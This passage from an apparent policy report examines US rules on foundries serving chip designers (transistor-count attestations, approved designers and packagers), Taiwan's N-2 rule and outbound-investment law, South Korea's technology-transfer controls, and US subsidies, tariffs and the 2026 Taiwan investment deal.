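| 16nm | 29 | 1,034 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5nm | 138 | 217 mm² | 290 mm² |

The accuracy of these areas depends on the density estimates. An earlier estimate for 5nm was 171 million transistors per mm², which would reduce the largest die with under 30 billion transistors to about 175 mm².

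An ordinary 16nm die cannot exceed the transistor limit. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm², at once, and a die of that size would have about 25 billion transistors. But two 16nm dies in the same package would exceed the limit if each measured more than about 517 mm². The American company Cerebras also exceeds it, by joining many exposures into one chip the size of a dinner plate. Its first such chip, made by TSMC at 16nm, had 1.2 trillion transistors. Cerebras is an approved designer, so it can use its own datasheet.

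A single 16nm die from a Chinese designer still needs an attestation, even though it could not have 30 billion transistors. The presumption depends on the node, and the attestation must cover the whole package.

The estimate overstates the real transistor count, so a foundry or OSAT can clear a chip immediately if the estimate is below the limit. In borderline cases, it can use design software to get a closer count from the layout file. For example, a 450 mm² die at 7nm has an estimated 41 billion transistors. If they were only as dense as those in Nvidia's A100, about 66 million per square millimetre, the software would count just under 30 billion and the chip would pass.

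The Ascend die that TSMC made for Sophgo would have exceeded the rule's transistor limit, since even at the A100's actual density it would have about 44 billion transistors. TSMC would have had to presume that the die was in 3A090.a, even if Sophgo had declared a TPP below the control limits and concealed that Huawei would put two dies in each 910C.

### Approved designers

BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers, most of them American. The list includes the big designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom), other large technology companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and defence contractors such as Raytheon. The few foreign companies include MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Infineon from Germany and Sony from Japan.

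Other companies can apply to a committee of several US agencies, which considers their compliance record, relationships with other companies and ability to prevent diversion. An applicant must describe its ownership and planned chips, keep records and agree to let US officials inspect its premises. BIS excluded companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country because they might come under strong pressure to give foundries false information. A rejected applicant can apply again and can still receive ordinary licences.

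### Authorized designers and the April 2026 extension

BIS created authorized status so that foundries could keep serving other designers in friendly countries while BIS vetted them. An authorized designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country. It cannot be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It must also agree to give the foundry information for reports to BIS.

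BIS added Taiwan by name but not Israel, which is also outside both groups. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers therefore cannot become authorized and need approved status instead. Until November 2026, they could also rely on the packager's transistor count.

The foundry fills in a vetting form for each authorized designer. Some questions are meant to expose shell companies, such as whether the designer lacks a website or its phone number has the wrong country code. Others cover whether its managers overlap with those of a restricted organisation, whether it is ordering too many chips for its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag it must resolve before going ahead. The foundry must also report the designer's products and quantities to BIS every quarter, for chips that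 fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to.

Sophgo could not have become an authorized designer, because it is a Chinese company. But a similar company with a Taiwanese or Japanese address might pass most of these checks if its owners prepared carefully. The questions about order size and senior staff would be harder to prepare for, and the quarterly reports would give BIS a chance to notice problems the foundry missed.

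Authorized status was always temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status to be authorized, and would have lost authorized status 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to 31 December 2026. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that designers needed more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

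A company that applies on 31 December 2026 will keep authorized status until 29 June 2027, unless BIS approves it sooner. Under the regulation, the 180 days run from the application date, so a company that applied before July 2026 and is still waiting could lose its status as soon as the deadline passes. BIS's summary of the extension suggests instead that all applicants get 180 days after the deadline. BIS may well intend this, since counting from the application date penalises companies for applying early.

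### TSMC and the move to approved packaging companies

BIS also published a list of 24 approved OSATs. It includes foundries that do their own packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. BIS chose them from companies already working on advanced logic chips and left out any headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This excluded JCET, China's largest packaging company.

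In February 2025, Chinese trade publications reported that TSMC had notified several Chinese designers that, from 31 January, it would hold back their chips made at 16nm or below unless an approved OSAT packaged them and TSMC had received a copy of the OSAT's attestation. TSMC did not publish the notice, but the reported terms closely match the rule.

Designers that had packaged their chips in China had to move the work to an approved OSAT or to the foundry itself. The requirement affected far more products than the November 2024 letter did, since even a modest 16nm chip for a camera or a network router needed a new packager. The amount of work that moved is not public.

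According to the Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the main users of the transistor-count attestations were small and medium-sized designers without approved status. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, including Samsung, so Korean companies were well placed to get some of this business.

The rule did not clearly require the packaging to leave China. A foundry that packages a chip itself must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but BIS set no such condition for approved OSATs, some of which have Chinese plants. BIS also did not explain whether a company's listing covered its subsidiaries. A designer could perhaps have moved its packaging from a Chinese company to a foreign-owned plant nearby, if the foundry accepted that plant's attestation.

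### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, sent BIS its objections in March 2025. It wanted BIS to exempt several kinds of low-risk work, but did not oppose the presumption itself.

The association asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design usually yields a few hundred dies, and each batch would need its own paperwork. If BIS would not exempt these wafers completely, the association suggested allowing each customer up to 600 unpackaged dies or 10 wafers per production run. These limits seem reasonable as far as supply is concerned, since they are small compared with the 2 million or more dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo. But an exemption would also let a Chinese designer test an AI chip at TSMC before having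 it made elsewhere. The association also asked BIS to exempt the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, which carry even less risk.

Another objection was that a foundry needs the OSAT's attestation about the finished package before it can ship the wafers, when the OSAT can only describe what it plans to build. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to let foundries ship to approved OSATs without an attestation. This would probably weaken the rule only slightly, because the OSAT must overcome the same presumption before it sends the packaged chips on.

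The association also pointed out that a company that only tests chips cannot confirm a transistor count. BIS still let these companies apply for the approved list. This should do little harm, because an approved OSAT can clear a chip only if it packages that chip.

Designers add dummy transistors, which do no computing, to make the pattern across the die more even and improve yield. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exclude them from the transistor count. Including them could push a borderline chip over the limit if a company counts transistors with design software, but makes no difference if it estimates the count from die area. BIS told companies to count "both active and passive" transistors, which may include dummies.

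The association's broadest request was to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, on the grounds that they are unlikely to be useful for training AI. Whether this would be safe depends on how much computing a designer can get from 10 billion transistors.

### Transistors and computing power

The table divides the TPP of three Nvidia chips by their transistor counts, then shows what smaller chips with the same ratios would achieve.

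| Chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | TPP at 30 billion | TPP at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 billion | 4,992 | 92 | About 2,800 | About 920 |
| H100 | 80 billion | 15,824 | 198 | About 5,900 | About 2,000 |
| H20 | 80 billion | 2,368 | 30 | About 890 | About 300 |

Transistor count is a poor measure of computing power. The H100 has more than twice as much computing power per transistor as the A100, which is only one generation older, and nearly seven times as much as the H20. Caches, communication circuits and disabled processing units add transistors without adding to TPP.

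The limit is also so high that some controlled chips fall below it. A chip with just under 30 billion transistors and the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors would have a higher TPP than an A100. Even with the A100's ratio, the chip would be controlled under 3A090.a, because its TPP would be over 1,600 and its performance density about 6.0. A packager could truthfully attest to either chip's transistor count, and the foundry would no longer have to presume that the chip was controlled.

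BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. This is probably true of ordinary orders, such as Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which the company says has 19 billion transistors. BIS's assumption is less convincing when a designer is deliberately trying to stay under the limit.

The same calculation weakens the case for a 10-billion-transistor exemption. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip of that size would have a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of 19.4, enough to put it in 3A090.a. The association offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or fast connections to other dies, which would make it much safer because small chips need both to replace a large accelerator effectively.

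BIS could have treated HBM more strictly in the rule. A package with HBM cannot use the higher transistor limits that start in 2027, but it can still pass if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. HBM is expensive, and few products use it other than accelerators and some specialised network and programmable chips, so its presence is a better sign of a chip's purpose than the exact transistor count.

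Transistor counts make false declarations easier to detect. A designer can understate the clock speed or claim to have disabled half the processing units, but neither changes the count. The designer also cannot easily hide a second die from the company that packages both. To stay under the limit, the designer has to divide the product among several packages. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, three packages could match an H100 on paper, but connecting them would add cost and delay.

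The November 2024 letter already covered accelerators of any transistor count that TSMC made at 7nm or newer for openly Chinese customers. The greater risk came from Chinese companies ordering through subsidiaries elsewhere or from foundries that had not received such a letter. By November 2026, according to 이, US officials were worried about front companies in Southeast Asia that split AI chips into designs under the limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS stopped accepting transistor counts that month for designers based in China and some other countries, or with parent companies there.

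## What Taiwan and South Korea let their chipmakers do abroad, 2021 to 2026

The American rules on chip designers limit whose orders a foundry may accept. Taiwan and South Korea, where the largest advanced chipmakers are based, also limit what those companies may build or send abroad. Taiwan's best-known limit, the N-2 rule, requires Taiwanese companies' fabs in other countries to stay at least two process generations behind N, the newest generation in production in Taiwan. TSMC started building in Arizona in 2021 and later in Japan, so the rule could determine how soon the newest AI chips are made outside Taiwan. Officials' descriptions of the rule contradict one another, and the law they cite does not contain it.

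### The law behind the N-2 rule

Taiwan's government gets its power over TSMC's foreign fabs from Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation. The old version required approval for foreign investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million), according to the Taipei Times. An advanced fab costs far more than that, so TSMC already had to apply. The economy ministry published a draft amendment in October 2024 (Deloitte Taiwan, *經濟部預告「產業創新條例」部分條文修正草案*, 2024), and the legislature passed it in April 2025.

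The English text from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs requires a company to get approval before it invests in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry consults other agencies and can then refuse or set conditions on any of four grounds:

- The investment affects national security.
- It harms the national economy.
- It affects Taiwan's compliance with international agreements.
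- The company has broken labour rules and caused a major dispute that is still unresolved.

The ministry can also order changes after a fab has opened and, in serious cases, make the company withdraw its investment.

Article 22 leaves the countries, technologies and amounts to the ministry's regulations and does not mention process nodes or generations. The Cabinet sets the date on which the new version takes effect. The one-generation version of the rule, N-1, came from Premier Cho Jung-tai's explanation of the amendment, according to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*. N-1 and N-2 are therefore policies the ministry can apply when using its power to refuse, but it can also approve a fab that breaks them.

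*Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025), a legal analysis of the amendment, describes a shift from monitoring money that leaves Taiwan to judging the risks of each investment in advance. Lee worries that this much discretion could turn companies into instruments of state policy. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission only recommended in January 2025 that member states review such investments and collect data on them.

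The official text of the amendment, *產業創新條例增訂第六十七條之三條文* (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2025), sets fines of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million for investing without approval. A company that then ignores an order to correct, stop or withdraw the investment, or one that breaks the ministry's conditions, faces NT$500,000 to NT$10 million each time. The highest fine is only about US$300,000, which would not deter a company spending billions on a fab. An order to withdraw, or the ministry's refusal of its next application, would be a greater threat to TSMC.

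### What officials have said the rule is

In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, said Taiwan's regulations did not yet allow TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad. TechSpot reported that overseas production had to lag by one generation. In January 2025 Kuo said private businesses should make their own decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* treated this as the end of a two-generation rule. In March another minister, Liu Chin-ching, told the legislature that N-1, the one-generation rule, applied to TSMC's latest American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).

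The N-2 rule returned shortly before TSMC began 2nm production in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reports that Lin Fa-cheng, deputy head of the National Science and Technology Council, explained that if TSMC developed a 1.2nm or 1.4nm process at home, it could use only its 1.6nm process abroad. His example fits either version of the rule, because 1.6nm is two steps behind 1.2nm but one step behind 1.4nm.

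Kung Ming-hsin, Kuo's successor, gave yet another account in February 2026. According to UDN's *繼赴美國之後 台積電將在熊本投資3奈米…經長龔明鑫這樣說*, Kung said that N-1 had been meant for investments in China and that regulations did not need to set a lag for other countries. Companies develop a process in Taiwan, put it into mass production there and only then take it abroad, so there is a lag anyway. A second UDN report on the same briefing, *台積日本廠直攻3奈米 經長：台灣產業不會「空洞化」*, adds that in practice the ministry also asks for a lag in other countries.

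### What counts as a generation

TSMC's 4nm process belongs to its 5nm generation, but A16, its 1.6nm process, is harder to classify. A16 is a version of the 2nm process that moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so the government could count it as 2nm or as a new generation.

The table compares the processes used at fabs abroad with the newest process in Taiwan at the time. The entries for 2027 and 2028 are plans. Those for 2028 assume that 1.4nm production in Taiwan, which TSMC has scheduled for that year, starts first.

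| Date | Newest process in Taiwan | Fab abroad | Generations behind if A16 counts as 2nm | Generations behind if A16 counts separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 3nm | Arizona, first fab: 4nm | One | One |
| Late 2024 | 3nm | Kumamoto, first fab: 12nm to 28nm | Four or more | Four or more |
| December 2026 | 2nm | Arizona, first fab: 4nm | Two | At least two |
| Second half of 2027 | 2nm or A16 | Arizona, second fab: 3nm | One | Two, once A16 is in production |
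| 2028 | 1.4nm | Kumamoto, second fab: 3nm | Two | Three |
| About 2028 | 1.4nm | Arizona: 2nm | One | Two |

Every fab in the table satisfies N-1. TSMC's first Arizona fab did not satisfy N-2 when it opened, and later did only because TSMC introduced 2nm in Taiwan. The two later Arizona entries satisfy N-2 only if A16 counts as a separate generation. Officials can therefore keep N-2 in name and still approve TSMC's plans by choosing what counts as a generation.

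### The Kumamoto approval

In June 2024 the ministry approved a second TSMC fab in Kumamoto, Japan, for several processes between 6nm and 40nm. On 31 March 2026 it allowed TSMC to switch the fab to 3nm (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei had attributed the change to demand for AI. The company plans to install the equipment and start production in 2028.

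The fab will process 15,000 wafers a month instead of 63,000, while the expected investment rises from $12.2 billion to $17 billion, according to NOWnews' *台積電日本熊本二廠改3奈米 投審會今點頭同意*. That raises the cost per wafer of monthly capacity from about $190,000 to $1.1 million. Even so, 15,000 wafers a month would be a useful addition to the supply of AI chips. If each wafer yielded enough good dies for 14 Blackwell-sized accelerators, the fab could supply about 2.5 million a year, provided it made nothing else and TSMC could package them all.

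When the ministry approved the change, TSMC's newest process in production was 2nm, one generation ahead of 3nm. The decision fits N-2 only if the ministry measured the gap as of 2028, when TSMC should be producing 1.4nm chips at home. The project did not go through a separate review of core technologies. Su Chi-yen, an official in the ministry's investment review department, said one was unnecessary because the department had already consulted the ministry's industrial development agency.

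In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States. Taiwan's Cabinet responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than N-2, since TSMC could keep its newest process in Taiwan and still use the previous one in Arizona.

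### Whether the rule has stopped anything

There is no public record of Taiwan refusing TSMC a fab in the United States or Japan. In early July 2026 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs approved $20 billion for a fab and an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. This was its sixth approval for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary and brought the total to $44 billion, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). SETN's *川普稱台晶片公司投資美國5千億美元 經部：以公司說明為宜* reports that TSMC's announced American investments had reached $265 billion by October, when the ministry said it respected companies' plans to serve customers abroad.

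So the ministry had approved about a sixth of the announced amount. Some of the rest may never need its approval, because the subsidiary can borrow money or reinvest its own income. But TSMC will probably need further approvals, and the ministry could use them to slow the move of a new process to Arizona.

Taiwan's total approved outbound investment is a poor guide to how much chipmaking is leaving the island. It tripled to $61.26 billion in the first seven months of 2026, mostly because of TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (2026). But $30 billion of TSMC's approved investment in that period was for a financial subsidiary in the British Virgin Islands. UDN's *台積電熊本廠升級3奈米製程 經濟部准了！* reports that the subsidiary will put the money mainly into bank deposits and dollar bonds.

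TSMC might avoid asking for approvals it expects the ministry to refuse, so the absence of refusals does not prove that the rule has no effect. TSMC began 3nm production in Taiwan in late 2022 and plans to start in Arizona almost five years later, but engineering explains most of that delay. A new process starts with low yields, and the people best able to raise them are the ones who developed it. Most of TSMC's researchers work in Taiwan. Staffing is also a problem, and co-chief operating officer Y.J. Mii has spoken of a gap in managing talent for the expansion abroad (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

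The delay may be getting shorter. In November 2024 Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, expected 2nm production in the United States in "more or less" 2028, about three years after Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024)). N-1 would allow this schedule if 1.4nm follows 2nm in Taiwan after about three years. Under N-2, TSMC would have to wait until the generation after 1.4nm was in production in Taiwan, probably in the early 2030s, unless A16 counted as a separate generation. A decision on 2nm in Arizona would therefore be the first real test of whether the government is willing to enforce N-2 against TSMC's plans.

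### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see its chip industry as protection against a Chinese attack. This idea is usually called the "silicon shield", after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison. If China attacked, it would lose a supply of chips it needs, and the United States has a reason to defend the fabs because it depends on them too. On this view, each advanced fab that TSMC builds abroad makes Taiwan a little less safe.

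The Arizona fabs became an issue in Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes a sharp debate over the fabs and the governing party's close relations with Washington. The party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, faced strong criticism from both rivals but won. Since then, the government has had to approve the fabs that Washington wants while reassuring voters that the best technology will stay in Taiwan. This may explain why officials give so many versions of the rule.

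China's dependence on Taiwanese chips is a weaker deterrent to invasion than it was before 2020. US controls have since cut Huawei and other Chinese AI chip designers off from TSMC's advanced processes, at least officially, so China has less to lose. It still buys phone processors and large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and its leaders might accept a severe economic loss to enforce it. An invasion would be unlikely to give them working fabs, because the fabs depend on foreign machines, spare parts and maintenance.

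American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan, but also a reason to pay for fabs elsewhere, which grows stronger as people worry more about a war. Taiwan could not remove that second reason by refusing to let TSMC build abroad, because American customers could move orders to Intel or Samsung. TSMC's fabs in Arizona might even strengthen Taiwan's relationship with the United States as long as they rely on research, engineers and packaging in Taiwan.

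In any case, Taiwan would keep most of the advanced capacity for years. Kung forecast that Taiwan would have 85% of combined Taiwanese and American capacity at 5nm and below in 2030, and 80% in 2036. A Cabinet spokesperson said Taiwan would keep 80% of the world's advanced capacity, but that figure is not comparable with Kung's, which leave out South Korea and Japan. If Kung is roughly right, losing Taiwan's fabs would still be disastrous for American chip designers in the mid-2030s.

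The N-2 rule does little to preserve this dependence. Nvidia does not need TSMC's newest process for Blackwell or Rubin, so the rule would eventually let TSMC make all such accelerators in Arizona, as long as newer processes stayed in Taiwan. For AI chips, the location of wafer and packaging capacity matters more than that of the newest node, and N-2 does not limit capacity.

### Taiwan's limits on customers

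Until 2025, Taiwan mostly let the United States decide which Chinese companies Taiwanese chipmakers could supply. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build fabs in China. Taiwan's Control Yuan then investigated whether the rules on chip exports and cooperation with Chinese chipmakers had gaps. It warned that the United States might retaliate if it thought Taiwan was helping China advance its technology.

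In June 2025 Taiwan's trade agency added Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries to its own Entity List for strategic high-tech goods, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to send them goods on the control list. This requirement applies to exports from Taiwan whether or not a factory uses American equipment, so it would remain even if the United States withdrew its foreign direct product rule. The listing changed little for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei openly in 2020. It mattered more for smaller suppliers of materials and equipment, although a permit system for goods may not cover all the services involved in building a fab.

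Violations carry modest fines of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (about $1,800 to $92,000), according to Law.asia's *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*. The government can also suspend a company's trading rights for up to a year or cancel its registration, which would be much more serious for an exporter.

In October 2026 Kung told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled goods. Shipping them to China without permission would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the interview. Kung gave no date for the change.

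US law already covers most of these chips, but American prosecutors struggle to reach a trader who works only in Taiwan. A Taiwanese offence would let local prosecutors act. It should help most against companies that ship servers directly to China or knowingly use an intermediary. Nvidia chips have reportedly also reached China through smuggling networks in Southeast Asia, and in those cases prosecutors would have to show that the Taiwanese exporter knew where the goods were going.

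### South Korea's core technologies

South Korea regulates the transfer of technology, while Taiwan's Article 22 regulates investment. The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, in force since 2007, lets the South Korean government designate "national core technologies" whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The owner of such a technology needs the industry ministry's approval to export it if the state helped pay for its development. Otherwise, the owner must report the export in advance, and the ministry can stop the transfer on security grounds.

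A second law, in force since 2022, requires approval for exporting "national strategic technologies", regardless of who funded their development. The chip technologies it covers include DRAM of the 16nm class or finer, NAND with at least 128 layers, and foundry processes of the 14nm class or finer. These limits are close to the US thresholds for advanced nodes. Samsung's upgrade of its Xi'an fab to 286-layer NAND involves both the South Korean and US governments because it uses a Korean process and many American machines.

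South Korea does not require a fixed lag between the processes its chipmakers use at home and those they use abroad. Samsung has been able to plan 2nm production in Taylor, Texas, although 2nm is also its newest process at home. The ministry can consider the destination, the technology and the safeguards in each case. This avoids arguments about what counts as a generation but makes its decisions harder to predict.

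The Korean penalties are also much heavier than those in Article 22. Since 2025, leaking a core technology abroad has carried a prison sentence of at least three years and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, or several million dollars. Taiwan also punishes the theft of its most important technologies with prison, but under its National Security Act rather than Article 22.

For AI chips, South Korea's controls matter most for HBM. The strategic list includes methods for stacking and testing DRAM, so the government has a say in SK Hynix's plan to package HBM in Indiana. Taiwan has no packaging equivalent of its N-2 rule.

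## Subsidies, tariffs and deals to move advanced fabs, 2020 to 2026

Taiwan can slow TSMC's expansion abroad, but most of the pressure to expand comes from the United States. Since 2020 the US government has offered chipmakers grants, tax credits and tariff exemptions to build advanced fabs in America. As of early December 2026, TSMC plans to invest $265 billion there and has one American fab making advanced chips in volume.

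### From one Arizona fab to ten

TSMC announced its Phoenix fab on 15 May 2020, the same day BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei. TSMC planned to process 20,000 wafers a month there at 5nm from 2024. TSMC has since expanded the plan four times, and the totals below are cumulative.

| Announced | Total investment | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
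| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |

President Trump put TSMC's total investment at $365 billion when he broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. A TSMC spokesperson said the total had not increased, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. Trump had probably counted the July increase twice.

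Trump's tariffs, which he credits for the investment, cannot explain the first fab. TSMC announced it during his first term, years before any chip tariff, and started building it under President Biden. Tariffs may have influenced the March 2025 increase in investment, which came soon after Trump threatened to tax imported chips, but TSMC also had commercial reasons to expand. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that American customers were urging it to speed up production, according to LatestLY's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027*. Wei also worried about whether Taiwan could supply enough electricity for more fabs.

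### What the CHIPS Act paid for

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for building and equipping chip plants. In late 2024 the Commerce Department awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, about $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung. It agreed to pay in instalments as the companies met construction and production targets. TSMC could also borrow up to $5 billion from the government.

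TSMC's grant came to about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to invest, but only 2.5% of the current total of $265 billion. The Act's tax credit should be worth far more. It originally covered 25% of qualifying investment in chip plants, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. If half of the $265 billion qualified at the higher rate, TSMC would save about $46 billion, or seven times its grant.

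The 2025 law kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. This gave chipmakers a reason to break ground early, even on fabs they would not need for years, and may have influenced the timing of TSMC's ceremony in December.

### What Arizona makes

| Arizona fab | Process | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
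| Third | 2nm and A16 | Under construction; volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fifth | Not announced | Construction has just begun |

TSMC applied for a permit for the fourth fab in January 2026. It also intends to make 1.4nm chips in Arizona but has not said when or in which fab, according to Mynavi News' *TSMCが米アリゾナ第5工場に着工、A14までの先端プロセスと先端パッケージングを米国内に集積* (2026).

The second fab is ahead of its latest schedule, which set the start of production for 2028, but behind the 2022 plan, which set it for 2026. TSMC has become faster at building abroad. It now needs four or five quarters to build a fab, down from about six, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), while its first Arizona project took up to three years.

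Nvidia's Blackwell is the main AI accelerator from the first fab, which also supplies Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the December ceremony that the company had shipped millions of EPYC processors made in Arizona. Data centres use these general-purpose server chips alongside accelerators. Apple's chairman, Tim Cook, expected the site to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

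TSMC does not publish the fab's monthly output, but Cook's figure allows a rough estimate. If each Apple chip measured 100 mm², a wafer would yield about 580 good ones at 0.1 defects per cm², so Apple would need

100 million ÷ (580 × 12) ≈ 14,000 wafers a month

It would need fewer if the total included small chips for watches. If the fab processes the 20,000 wafers a month planned in 2020, at least 6,000 are left for other customers. At 14 Blackwell accelerators per wafer, 6,000 wafers a month would supply about a million accelerators a year, but only if Nvidia got all of them. AMD's orders alone must take a substantial share, though actual capacity may be higher than planned.

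Yield does not seem to be a problem. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American subsidiary, said in a webinar that trial production in Phoenix had a yield about 4 percentage points higher than comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. This was an early figure from the company itself, for a family of processes it had been running in Taiwan since 2020, so it is weak evidence of how quickly TSMC could master a new process in Arizona.

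AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that the company paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona than for the same chips from Taiwan. TSMC has told investors that its overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later, so its shareholders are bearing part of the cost too.

Blackwell wafers made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. In December, TSMC again promised advanced packaging in Arizona, but Mynavi News notes that the announcement did not specify the technology, capacity or start date.

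### The first chip tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In December 2025 the Commerce Department concluded that chip imports pose such a threat, because the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. Trump responded on 14 January 2026 by proclaiming a 25% tariff on a few advanced chips and saying that broader tariffs might follow (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026).

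The tariff applies only to chips, and products containing them, in two narrow performance bands. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) gives the limits:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

Nvidia's H200 falls in the first band, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X falls in the second, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names both chips as targets. The tariff does not apply to the older H100, because its memory is slower, or to Blackwell, because its TPP is too high.

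The bands are probably this narrow because the tariff is aimed at chips bound for China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan, so the government could collect its share through a 25% import tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as falling on chips not intended for American use. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out. In practice, the tariff works more as a fee on exports to China than as protection for American fabs.

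Chips for American use are mostly exempt from the 25% tariff, including those for research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products and the public sector. The exemption that matters most for AI covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that the country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost importers about $36 billion if they had bought the same amount.

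The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was due to update Trump on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had still not published the review by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

### From an even split to the January 2026 agreement

In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that half the chips Americans needed should come from American fabs and half from Taiwan. He argued that the United States could not count on being able to defend Taiwan while it depended on the island for nearly all its advanced chips. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said a few days later that the negotiators had never discussed an even split and that Taiwan would not agree to one.

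The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 15 January 2026, the day after the tariff proclamation. It does not appear to require any particular split. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* lists two financial commitments:

- Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment by Taiwanese companies.

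Some press reports confused the companies' investments with the government's guarantees, which are only promises to repay lenders if borrowers cannot. Washington Examiner's *Taiwan pledges $250 billion in US chipmaking trade deal* reports that Taiwan's government would make the direct investments. The official accounts also differ. According to Focus Taiwan, Cheng described guarantees of "up to" $250 billion, which would support the companies' $250 billion of investments. On that reading, the same factory could count toward both totals, so adding them to get a "$500 billion deal" would be wrong.

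Much of the direct investment may not be new either. RegFollower reports that the $250 billion includes the $100 billion TSMC had pledged in 2025. If TSMC's July 2026 increase also counts, TSMC accounts for $200 billion of the total.

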